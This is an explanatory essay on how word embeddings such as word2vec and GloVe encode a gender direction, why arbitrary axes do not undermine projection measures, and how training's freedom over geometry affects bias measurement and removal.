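# The gender direction in word embeddings: arbitrary axes, projection measures of bias, and whether bias can be removed

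## What word embeddings are and how they are compared

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A training program computes these numbers from a large body of text, using only which words occur near which. Research on gender often uses two such tables, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives their sizes. Stanford's GloVe table covers 400,000 words and was built from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news. Google's word2vec table has 3 million entries, including some phrases such as "New York", and was built from about 100 billion words of news. Each vector in both tables has 300 numbers.

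Nobody assigned meanings to the individual axes of the embedding space, but a line through the space runs from masculine words to feminine ones. Words whose definitions mention neither sex, such as the names of occupations, fall at different points along it. Researchers call this line the gender direction. They have used it to measure stereotypes in text and have tried to remove those stereotypes by deleting it. How can the line have a meaning when the axes have none? Does deleting it remove the bias, or only the most convenient way to detect it?

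Both tables are static embeddings, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money share an entry. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, with a separate vector for each word in each sentence. Static embeddings are an older technology, but people still build and use them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained a 2024 edition of GloVe because the language had changed since the 2014 original. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) compares gender associations in 12 models, from word2vec to a current OpenAI embedding model, still by placing each term along a line between two contrasting poles.

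### Learning from neighbours

Word embeddings rest on an idea from linguistics that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea in skip-gram, a training method that needs little compute and became the best-known part of word2vec. A skip-gram model is trained to predict the words around each word in a text.

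Every word has two vectors, a word vector used when the word is at the centre and a context vector used when it is a neighbour of another word. In the sentence "The nurse said she would call," when "nurse" is at the centre, "she" is one of its neighbours. The program multiplies the word vector of "nurse" and the context vector of "she" number by number and adds up the results to get their dot product. The larger the dot product, the higher the probability the model assigns to "she" as a neighbour of "nurse".

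Turning dot products into proper probabilities requires comparing "she" with every other word in the vocabulary at every step, and a vocabulary may contain millions of words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) avoids this with negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws random words to serve as fake neighbours, 5 to 20 for a small body of text and 2 to 5 for a large one. It then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the dot product for the real pair and lower it for the fake ones. After billions of these adjustments the table is finished, and most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

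Where do the dot products end up? Write $w$ for a word vector, $c$ for a context vector and $k$ for the number of fakes per real pair. If training could set each dot product independently of all the others, then, as Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014, it would settle at

$$w \cdot c = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k .$$

The fraction compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). The PMI is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and log 4, about 1.39, if they occur together four times as often as that.

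Computed for every pair, this quantity would fill a huge table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Skip-gram never builds that table, but training amounts to looking for two much narrower tables, the word vectors and the context vectors, whose product comes close to it. Mathematicians call this matrix factorisation, by analogy with splitting 15 into 3 and 5.

The two narrow tables are far too small to reproduce the big one exactly. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. At 500 numbers per vector, the two narrow tables together hold about 190 million. With five fake pairs for each real one, the value of skip-gram's training objective was 36% away from its optimum at that size, and 7% away with 1,000 numbers per vector. The formula therefore gives the target of training, which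 real embeddings only approximate. For a long time it was unclear which approximation they reach. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for a close simplification of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. In their account, training learns the strongest patterns in a table much like the PMI table, one at a time, until it has used all the available dimensions.

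GloVe also produces word vectors, but it starts by counting how often words occur near each other. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) motivate the method with the words "ice" and "steam". In their text, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. "Water" is related to both words and "fashion" to neither, and their ratios are close to one (1.36 and 0.96). The ratio is therefore far from one only for words that distinguish "ice" from "steam". With "she" and "he" in their place, the same ratio would pick out words that are more probable near one pronoun than near the other.

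To get such ratios into the geometry, GloVe training fits

$$w \cdot c + b_w + b_c \approx \log X_{wc},$$

where $X_{wc}$ is the count of how often the context word appears within ten words of the other (closer neighbours count for more), and $b_w$ and $b_c$ are one extra number per word, which can soak up the fact that some words are simply common. Pairs with a count below 100 get less weight in the fit, and pairs that never meet get none. Pennington and colleagues do not discard the context vectors. They add the two vectors of each word together and publish the sum.

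### Five pieces of arithmetic

Almost everything researchers do with a finished table uses the same few operations. An invented table with two numbers per word is enough to show them.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| man | 5 | −10 |
| woman | 11 | −2 |
| king | 1 | −7 |
| queen | 7 | 1 |
| nurse | 8 | −1 |

The **dot product** of "man" and "woman" is 5 × 11 + (−10) × (−2) = 75.

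The **length** of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The vector for "man" has length √(25 + 100) = √125, or about 11.2, and the vector for "woman" has the same length.

The **cosine** of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, here 75 / (√125 × √125) = 0.6. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. People usually define a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding as the words with the highest cosine to it.

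A **projection** measures how far a vector extends along a chosen direction. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (6, 8), which has length 10. Dividing by 10 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one, or unit vector. The projection of "nurse" on it is the dot product 8 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 4. The projection of "woman" is 5 and that of "man" is −5, so this imaginary "nurse" is close to the feminine end. The gender direction combines both columns of the table, so neither column alone represents gender.

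The first **principal component** of a set of vectors is the direction along which they spread out most, after their average is subtracted from each. For "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", it is again (0.6, 0.8). The squared projections along this direction add up to 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100, against 25 for the direction at right angles to it, so it accounts for 80% of the spread. It corresponds to gender because the four words differ mainly in gender. In a whole vocabulary, other differences dominate. Karkada and colleagues found that the leading components of embeddings trained on Wikipedia correspond to broad topics. Finding a gender direction this way therefore requires choosing words that differ mainly in gender.

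Training controls the dot products between word vectors and *context* vectors, whereas the cosines and projections above compare word vectors with each other. Words in similar contexts should get similar word vectors, and in practice they do, but Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram has this effect.

### King, queen, man, woman

The best-known example of arithmetic on word vectors is slightly older than word2vec. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took vectors from a different kind of neural network, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, and noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. Subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and the result lies very close to "queen". In the invented table the sum is exact:

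$$(1,-7) - (5,-10) + (11,-2) = (7,1).$$

In a real table, no word is exactly at the computed point, so the program returns the word with the highest cosine to it. The word2vec team turned this into a test with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. One category was "man–woman", with pairs such as brother and sister or grandson and granddaughter.

The PMI formula goes some way towards explaining the pattern. Subtract the formula for "queen" from the formula for "king", with the same context word in both, and most terms cancel:

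$$(w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{queen}}) \cdot c = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})} .$$

The difference between two word vectors therefore encodes the ratios from the ice and steam example. If the ratios for "king" and "queen" are about the same as those for "man" and "woman" across context words, the two vector differences must be about equal. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe a simplified language in which this holds. Each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not), and each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the rest. Vectors built from the PMI table of such a language satisfy the analogies exactly. Real language is less regular, but the model fits the otherwise puzzling finding that analogies survive even when researchers remove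 the word pairs that exemplify them from the corpus. The gender offset comes from the words that appear near masculine and feminine words across the whole text, and does not depend on sentences that mention kings and queens together.

The analogy test overstates how well embeddings solve analogies, though, because the standard programs forbid the three words of the question as answers. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction for the Google News vectors in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accuracy on the word2vec test fell from 74% to 21%. In most of the failures, the answer was the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Adding the offset often moves the point so little that "king" is still the nearest word.

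The ban on returning input words matters even more for gender bias. When the usual program searches for the word that is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man", it returns "gynecologist". Only with the ban lifted can it return "doctor", which most people would call the unbiased answer, and it does. Nissim and colleagues think the bias in embeddings is real but that analogies are a poor way to show it. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at the offset itself rather than the word a search returns.

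### Schmidt's subtraction

In the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (October 2015), Ben Schmidt examined the offset itself. He used a skip-gram model with 500 numbers per word, trained on about 14 million reviews of university teachers from the website RateMyProfessors. He subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and listed the words with the largest positive or negative cosines to the result. Besides pronouns, the feminine end included "ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess", and the masculine end included "jerk".

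Then he took the direction out. The operation, vector rejection, subtracts from a word its projection along a direction. For "nurse" in the invented table, that means (8, −1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, −4.2), a vector whose projection on the gender direction is zero. Schmidt did this to every word in his model, first with the difference between "he" and "she" and then with the difference between "man" and "woman". (Unless those two directions stand at right angles, the second subtraction puts back a little of what the first took out.)

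Schmidt wanted to learn how the network of meanings in these reviews would look "if patterns that map onto gender did not exist". Before the change, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, its nearest neighbour was "he", "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth, and "professor" had replaced "teacher", presumably because students more readily give men the grander title. Schmidt also searched the altered space for masculine and feminine words that had become each other's closest neighbours, and found 377 pairs. Many were predictable, such as "uncle" and "aunt", but others were "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosophy" and "sociology".

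He did not think he had freed the language of gender. In his post, he asked whether the method rejected the gender binary in the usual sense, and answered that it did not. It lets a reader fixate on gender and see how much it affects the text. A year later, Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), proposed this kind of subtraction as a repair, to rid word vectors of stereotypes.

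## Why single coordinates carry no meaning and a direction can

Schmidt's gender direction was a list of 500 numbers, one for each axis of his model. Nobody had given any of those axes a meaning, but a combination of them can still have one, and an example with two axes shows why.

### Turning the whole table

Take a finished skip-gram model and rotate all its vectors about the origin by the same amount, word vectors and context vectors alike. The numbers in the table change, but every length and every angle stays as it was, and so does every dot product. In symbols, a rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. (Reflections satisfy this too, and count as rotations here.) For any word vector $w$ and context vector $c$,

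$$(Qw)\cdot(Qc) = w^\top Q^\top Q\,c = w\cdot c .$$

Skip-gram training scores a table only by the dot products between its word vectors and its context vectors, and rotating both sets of vectors together leaves those products unchanged. GloVe also uses two extra numbers per word, one for each of its vectors, which the rotation doesn't change either. The rotated table therefore fits the text exactly as well as the original. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, make the same point about latent semantic analysis, an older method that factorises a table of words and contexts directly. Some stretching and shearing also leaves the score unchanged, but it alters angles, which raises a different problem.

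Bayesian statisticians often estimate an unknown number by averaging over all its plausible values. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) points out that this average is zero for every coordinate of every word in a skip-gram model, because flipping every sign in a table of coordinates gives another table that is exactly as plausible. To get meaningful averages, Yrjänäinen and colleagues had to hold fixed as many context vectors as the model has dimensions.

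The axes of a word embedding can change when the model is retrained. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings, using fastText, a relative of word2vec. For each of the 100 axes in one model, he collected the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, then looked for the axis in the other model that shared the most of these words. The matches were poor, but they became much better for the leading axes after he rotated each model to a standard orientation. Zobnin also showed that if two models agree closely on the cosines between words, one must be very nearly a rotation of the other. A meaning that a researcher finds on one axis of a model may therefore be spread over dozens of axes in another.

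### He, she and nurse

Here is another invented table, with "he" at (2, 1), "she" at (1, 2) and "nurse" at (1, 3). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (−1, 1), a mixture of both axes in equal amounts. Its length is √2, so the projection of "nurse" on it is

$$\frac{(-1)\times 1 + 1\times 3}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt 2} \approx 1.41 .$$

If we rotate the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise and leave the words where they are, a word at $(x, y)$ gets the new coordinates $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(y-x)/\sqrt2$.

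| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| he | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| she | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| nurse | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) |
| she − he | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| projection of "nurse" on she − he | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second coordinate of "nurse" has dropped from 3 to 1.41, although nothing about the word has changed, so a single coordinate means nothing by itself. The difference between "she" and "he" was a mixture of both axes and now lies along the second axis alone. Someone who saw only the second version of the table would say it has a gender axis. But the projection of "nurse" onto the difference between "she" and "he" is 1.41 in both versions, and its dot product with "she" is 7 in both.

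Rotating the axes changes a direction's coordinates but not the direction itself. For example, a road that runs north-east is a mixture of north and east on an ordinary map, and runs straight up the page on a map with a tilted grid, but it is the same road. Similarly, the gender direction had weights −1 and 1 on the original axes, and rotating the axes changed only the weights. Describing it as "a linear combination of arbitrary axes" is correct but isn't a criticism, because the same is true of every direction in every coordinate system.

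### What is arbitrary and what is not

People who raise the objection often conflate three claims: that the axes are arbitrary, that the direction is arbitrary, and that the choice of words used to define the direction is arbitrary.

The axes are arbitrary, at least with respect to the training objective. In *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, Papageorgiou (2026) proves the equivalent result for embeddings of categories in statistical prediction and draws the usual conclusion that analysts should interpret the relationships between vectors, not the coordinate values.

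In a given table, the positions of "she" and "he" determine the direction between them, and any rotation of the table turns that direction along with all the words. An arbitrary direction, drawn at random in 300 dimensions, would be almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine typically around 0.05 in absolute value.

The objection has some force when applied to the choice of words. Suppose the invented table also has "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (2, 3). Their difference is (−1, 2), and the projection of "nurse" on it is 2.24 instead of 1.41. Rotating the axes cannot reconcile the two figures, because they measure slightly different things. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), a sociological study of questions such as whether "opera" is more feminine than "jazz", treats each such pair as an approximation to the gender dimension and averages several. This is sensible, but someone still has to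 choose which pairs to average. Critics of a gender measurement should question that choice rather than the axes.

### When training does favour some axes

The argument so far depends only on the training objective, which scores tables of word vectors and treats the axes like any other directions. But the program that searches for a good table may treat the axes differently.

Plain gradient descent does not depend on the choice of axes. It moves each vector in the direction that improves the score fastest, and turning the axes doesn't change that direction. Most language models, however, learn with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a separate record for each number in the model and uses it to rescale that number's steps. Adam can therefore take a different step when the axes turn, even with the same data and score. Suppose the best correction to some vector points along (1, 3). Gradient descent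 moves along (1, 3), but Adam's first step evens out the two numbers and moves along (1, 1). In the turned axes of the example, the same correction is (2.83, 1.41). Adam also evens this out to (1, 1), which points along (0, 1) in the original axes.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) follows this effect through full training runs. Singh made copies of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head and so computed the same function. The copies continued to match when trained with gradient descent. With Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine what the heads attend to differed by 56%. The starting axes can therefore influence which solution Adam reaches, not just how that solution is labeled.

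Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if those axes behave differently from other directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated what causes one. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In theory, its axes should be as arbitrary as those of a word embedding, but in their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates out of 1,280 that sometimes took extreme values. When they rotated the whole trained model, its predictions barely changed, so the finished model did not depend on those axes. When they trained models with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, the models performed as well as before and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the privileged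 basis but did not prove it.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values are extreme. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that keeps its records in a rotated coordinate system, which almost eliminates the outliers. Together, these results are strong evidence that the optimiser creates the special axes.

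Axes also become privileged when a network has a step that treats coordinates one at a time. Many networks, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. In the original axes "he" is (2, 1), which this step leaves unchanged. In the turned axes "he" is (2.12, −0.71), which the step changes to (2.12, 0), the point halfway between "he" and "she". The axes of such a network are not arbitrary, because turning them would change what the network computes. Skip-gram and GloVe have no such step, since their vectors go straight into a dot product.

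GloVe is still a hard case, because Pennington and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad (*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, 2024), which also scales the steps of each number separately, so its axes may carry some meaning. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia and compared its 300 axes with 110 categories of words, such as sciences, metals and tools (*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, 2017). For each axis, they took the words at either extreme and counted what share of the best-matching category appeared among them. The average was 12.0% for GloVe, 5.1% for a table of random numbers and 71.3% for axes they built from the categories themselves.

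The gap between 12.0% and 5.1% is weak evidence that the raw axes carry meaning, because random numbers are the wrong comparison. The names of sciences lie close together in GloVe, whereas they would be scattered in a table of random numbers. Almost any line through GloVe's space, even one drawn at random, should therefore have several of them near one end. A fair test would compare GloVe with a randomly rotated copy of itself, which Şenel and colleagues did not do.

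de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of another that responded most similarly to 627 sentences. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the models' own axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. The difference was close to zero before training and grew as training went on. The models' own axes also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words, better than random axes did. But an optimal rotation did far better than either, so even in these models most of the meaningful structure does not lie along the axes.

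The axes are completely arbitrary under the training objective, but only approximately arbitrary in some trained models. The gender direction does not depend on whether the axes are arbitrary. Even if an axis of GloVe had a meaning, the projection of "nurse" on the difference between "she" and "he" would not change.

### Choosing axes that mean something

Since a rotation costs nothing, researchers can pick one that makes an axis meaningful, as the 45-degree turn did for gender. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016) presents a method, Densifier, that learns such a rotation from labelled words and gathers sentiment, concreteness and word frequency into a few coordinates each. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) replaces the learning with a formula. The formula finds the direction that lines up best with the differences between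 words with opposite labels and least with the differences between words that share a label. (GN-GloVe, a later variant of GloVe, builds gender into one coordinate during training instead.)

Rotating an embedding table can gather information about a property into one coordinate only if the table already contains that information. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, trained a classifier to predict the grammatical gender of nouns from their vectors. The study tested whether speakers describe a key differently when their language makes the word masculine, as German does, or feminine, as Spanish does. Articles and adjectives reveal a noun's gender, so Kann first reduced words to their dictionary forms. The results for nine languages suggested that the grammatical gender of an inanimate noun does not influence the words people use around it.

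A dedicated axis also doesn't show that a property is important, because for any direction, even "banana" minus "parliament", some rotation makes it an axis. A method that finds meaningful axes without labels is more interesting. Zobnin took each model's principal components as its standard orientation, and found foreign words, surnames and function words such as prepositions at the extremes of the leading ones. He scored an axis as interpretable if similar words have similar values on it, and proved that the total score over all axes is the same for every rotation. By that measure, making the first few axes more interpretable makes the others less so.

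*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) had more success with independent component analysis. The method first rescales the space so that the words spread out equally in all directions. It then rotates the space until the values along each axis look as unlike a bell curve as possible, which tends to produce axes on which a few words score very high and most score near zero. In a skip-gram model, "ferrari" scored high on both an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things. If the words formed a perfectly bell-shaped cloud, the method would have no preferred axes to find, because such a cloud looks the same from every side after rescaling.

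Yamagiwa and colleagues also randomly rotated and rescaled the coordinates beforehand. On one set of embeddings, matching axes between English and other languages found the right translation for 43.27% of words before this scrambling and 43.31% after it. These axes must therefore come from the arrangement of the words, not from the original coordinates. In that sense an embedding has natural axes, though they are not the ones in the file. The five that they label in their comparison of seven languages concern first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Gender is not among them, and a researcher who wants a gender direction still has to choose which words define it.

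## Why training does not fix angles or projections

A rotation moves word vectors and context vectors by the same matrix, but the training score can stay the same even when the two sets move differently. Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every word vector by it, and multiply every context vector by its inverse transpose, written $A^{-\top}$. Then

$$(Aw)\cdot(A^{-\top}c) = w^\top A^\top A^{-\top}c = w\cdot c .$$

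If $A$ stretches the first axis threefold, its inverse transpose shrinks that axis to a third, and the two effects cancel in every product of a word vector with a context vector. The new table therefore fits the text exactly as well as the old one. But the products of word vectors with each other change, and cosines and projections depend on those products.

Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, pointed out that skip-gram training does not determine the angles between word vectors, and noted that GloVe has the same problem. In their toy example, two word vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Applying one of the matrices they consider raises that cosine to 0.99 without changing the training score.

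### A teacher who changes sides

In the earlier example, "he" is at (2, 1) and "she" is at (1, 2). We add "teacher" at (1, 1.1) and assume that each word's context vector starts out equal to its word vector. We then multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 3.

| | Original table | Stretched table |
|---|---|---|
| he | (2, 1) | (6, 1) |
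| she | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| teacher | (1, 1.1) | (3, 1.1) |
| cosine of "teacher" with "she" | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| cosine of "teacher" with "he" | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| projection of "teacher" on she − he | 0.07 | −2.50 |
| context vector of "she" minus that of "he" | (−1, 1) | (−0.33, 1) |
| product of "teacher" with that context difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Stretching the table moves "teacher" from being closer to "she" to being closer to "he", and changes its projection on the gender direction from slightly feminine to strongly masculine. Both tables have the same training loss, and squashing the stretched table would give back the original, so neither is a damaged version of the other.

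The last row of the table stays put because it reflects the text itself. If training reaches the target that Levy and Goldberg derived, the product of a word with the context difference is

$$w_{\text{teacher}}\cdot(c_{\text{she}}-c_{\text{he}}) = \log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{teacher})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{teacher})} - \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} .$$

A value of 0.1 means that the ratio of "she" to "he" is about 1.11 times as high near "teacher" as in the text overall, and no change of geometry can alter this.

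*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends, for neural networks in general, that analysts prefer quantities that survive such changes, but measuring gender with this product has two drawbacks. It requires the context vectors, which most users discard. It also measures how often "teacher" occurs *near* the two pronouns, while a cosine between word vectors is supposed to reflect whether "teacher" occurs in the same kinds of places as they do. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* gives a reason to want the second measure. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what readers would not assume, so simply counting how often words occur together would make "nurse" a masculine word.

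### How much room there is

Carrington and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two functions. The training objective stays the same under every invertible matrix. The evaluation, usually a comparison of cosines with human judgements, stays the same only under rotations and a uniform change of scale. An invertible $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ free numbers. Rotations account for $d(d-1)/2$ of them and the overall scale for one more, which leaves

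$$d^2 - \frac{d(d-1)}{2} - 1 = \frac{d(d+1)}{2} - 1 .$$

In two dimensions the result is 2, one number for the line along which to stretch and one for how much to stretch. In 300 dimensions it is 45,149. The training objective does not determine any of these numbers, and all of them can affect cosines.

Researchers had been making one of these choices for years, usually calling it parameter tuning. Latent semantic analysis uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the table of words and contexts into a list of patterns and gives each pattern a strength, its singular value. The researcher then chooses how to divide the strengths between the word vectors and the context vectors. If $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of strengths, scaling the word vectors by $\Sigma^{1-\alpha}$ and the context vectors by $\Sigma^{\alpha}$ gives the same product for any exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha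 = 0$ the word vectors carry all of the strength, with $\alpha = 1/2$ the two sides share it equally, and with $\alpha = 1$ every pattern counts equally in the word vectors.

People tuned this exponent because some values did better on word tests. Carrington and colleagues observe that tuning it searches a single curve through the huge set of equally good solutions, and they found nothing special about that curve. Replacing the singular values with arbitrary numbers did about as well on a test of similarity ratings for 353 word pairs. The exponent could matter a good deal for gender. If gender is a weak pattern compared with the broad topics that dominate a vocabulary, raising $\alpha$ increases gender's share of every word vector, and measuring bias by cosine would show more of it.

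Carrington and colleagues also stretched the axes of two published tables to match human ratings as closely as possible. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec and from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe. I would not put much weight on the size of these gains, because they adjusted 300 stretch factors to fit only 353 word pairs, and they themselves call for cross-validation.

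Even so, stretching GloVe closes most of the gap between its score and that of the unstretched word2vec table. A reader might otherwise have attributed that gap to a better training method.

The vectors in language models have the same freedom. A language model's last step multiplies a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word, much as skip-gram multiplies word and context vectors. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that if two such models make exactly the same predictions, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. If the predictions are merely close, by the usual measure, the two models can have vectors that no linear map matches up.

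### Which claims about gender survive

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask researchers to state which changes of a space they regard as mere changes of description. They work with three nested groups of changes: rotations, rotations with uniform scaling, and all invertible maps. (Each group also allows shifting all the vectors by the same amount.) Applied to gender, their sorting looks like this:

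| Claim | Rotation | Rotation and uniform scaling | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" − "man" equals "she" − "he" | survives | survives | survives |
| Some linear classifier separates feminine from masculine words | survives | survives | survives |
| "teacher" has a higher cosine with "she" than with "he" | survives | survives | fails |
| The gender direction is the leading principal component of a set of words | survives | survives | fails |
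| The projection of "teacher" on "she" − "he" is 0.07 | survives | fails | fails |

The first row implies that the parallel offsets behind the analogies do not depend on the geometry, although the search for the nearest word does. It also implies that averaging the differences of several gender pairs is safer than taking their principal component, because the principal component is defined by spread, which depends on how length is measured, and an average can be computed without measuring length.

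GloVe's objective also does not fix the origin of the space. Adding the same vector $t$ to every word vector changes each word's dot product with a context vector $c$ by $t \cdot c$, and GloVe can cancel this change by adjusting the separate number it learns for that context word. The shift adds the same amount to every word's projection on the gender direction, which preserves the order of the words but can move some of them across zero, from masculine to feminine or the reverse.

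Yao and colleagues also distinguish two lists of numbers that researchers often treat as interchangeable. One is a difference between word vectors, such as "she" minus "he". The other is the weights of a linear classifier that tells feminine words from masculine ones. In the example's original table, both can be (−1, 1), since a classifier with those weights gives "she" a score of 1, "he" a score of −1 and "teacher" a score of 0.1. After the stretch, the difference is (−3, 1), but the weights have to become (−0.33, 1) for the classifier to give the same scores. The cosine between the two lists therefore falls from 1 to 0.6.

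When an invertible matrix $A$ is applied to the word vectors, a difference $v$ between them becomes $Av$, while a classifier's weights $u$ become $A^{-\top}u$, as context vectors do. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions no rule can convert weights into differences consistently under all invertible maps, unless someone first chooses an inner product. So anyone who compares a subtracted gender direction with a classifier's gender direction by cosine, or uses one in place of the other, is assuming an inner product.

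The effect of removing a gender direction also depends on the geometry. Schmidt's vector rejection, applied to "teacher" in the original table, gives (1.05, 1.05), whose product with the context difference is 0. In the stretched table it gives (0.63, 1.89), whose product with the context difference is 1.68. This product is the measure that does not depend on geometry, and for "teacher" it was originally 0.1, so an operation meant to neutralise the word has taken it from almost neutral to strongly associated with "she". The example is extreme, but it applies the method exactly as specified. The later erasure method LEACE avoids this problem by defining success by what a linear classifier can recover, which no invertible map changes.

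### Proposals for choosing a geometry

Analysts can fix the geometry that training leaves open. One method, from Carrington and colleagues, requires the word vectors to spread out equally in all directions, meaning that the sum of $ww^\top$ over the vocabulary is the identity matrix. The only remaining freedom is rotation, which does not change cosines. If the three words of the example are the whole vocabulary, the cosine of "teacher" is 0.77 with "she" and 0.56 with "he", whether one starts from the original table or the stretched one. The requirement makes the cosines unique but does not reliably improve them. On the 353 rated pairs, it raised GloVe's score from 0.601 to 0.641 and lowered word2vec's from 0.700 to 0.645.

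Another remedy works when the table of counts is symmetric, as it is when words serve as each other's contexts. One can then require each word's two vectors to be equal, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$ and selects the original table in the example. Carrington and colleagues prefer this to adding the two vectors, as GloVe does, because the sum is not in general an optimal solution of GloVe's objective. They also suggest learning the matrix from labelled data, with cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

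In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a causal inner product to tie cosines and projections in a language model to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Under a causal inner product, the directions of causally separable concepts are at right angles, so a step from masculine to feminine does not also count as a step towards French.

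In practice, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) sets out, researchers compute it by adjusting for covariance:

$$\langle x, y\rangle = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y ,$$

where $\Sigma$ now stands for the covariance matrix of the model's output word vectors. This is the same as whitening the space, that is, rescaling it until the words spread equally in all directions, and then using the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the proposal as a particular choice of $A$ for the output words, with the inverse transpose for the contexts. The attraction is easy to check. If all the word vectors change by a matrix $B$, then $\Sigma$ becomes $B\Sigma B^\top$, the $B$s cancel, and every inner product between differences of words stays the same.

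The evidence that this geometry is the right one is much weaker. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), Park and colleagues found that directions for gender, translation and other features were mutually orthogonal when the concepts were separable. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can produce the same effect without any causal separability. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports the orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it should not occur. The theory also covers only a model's last layer.

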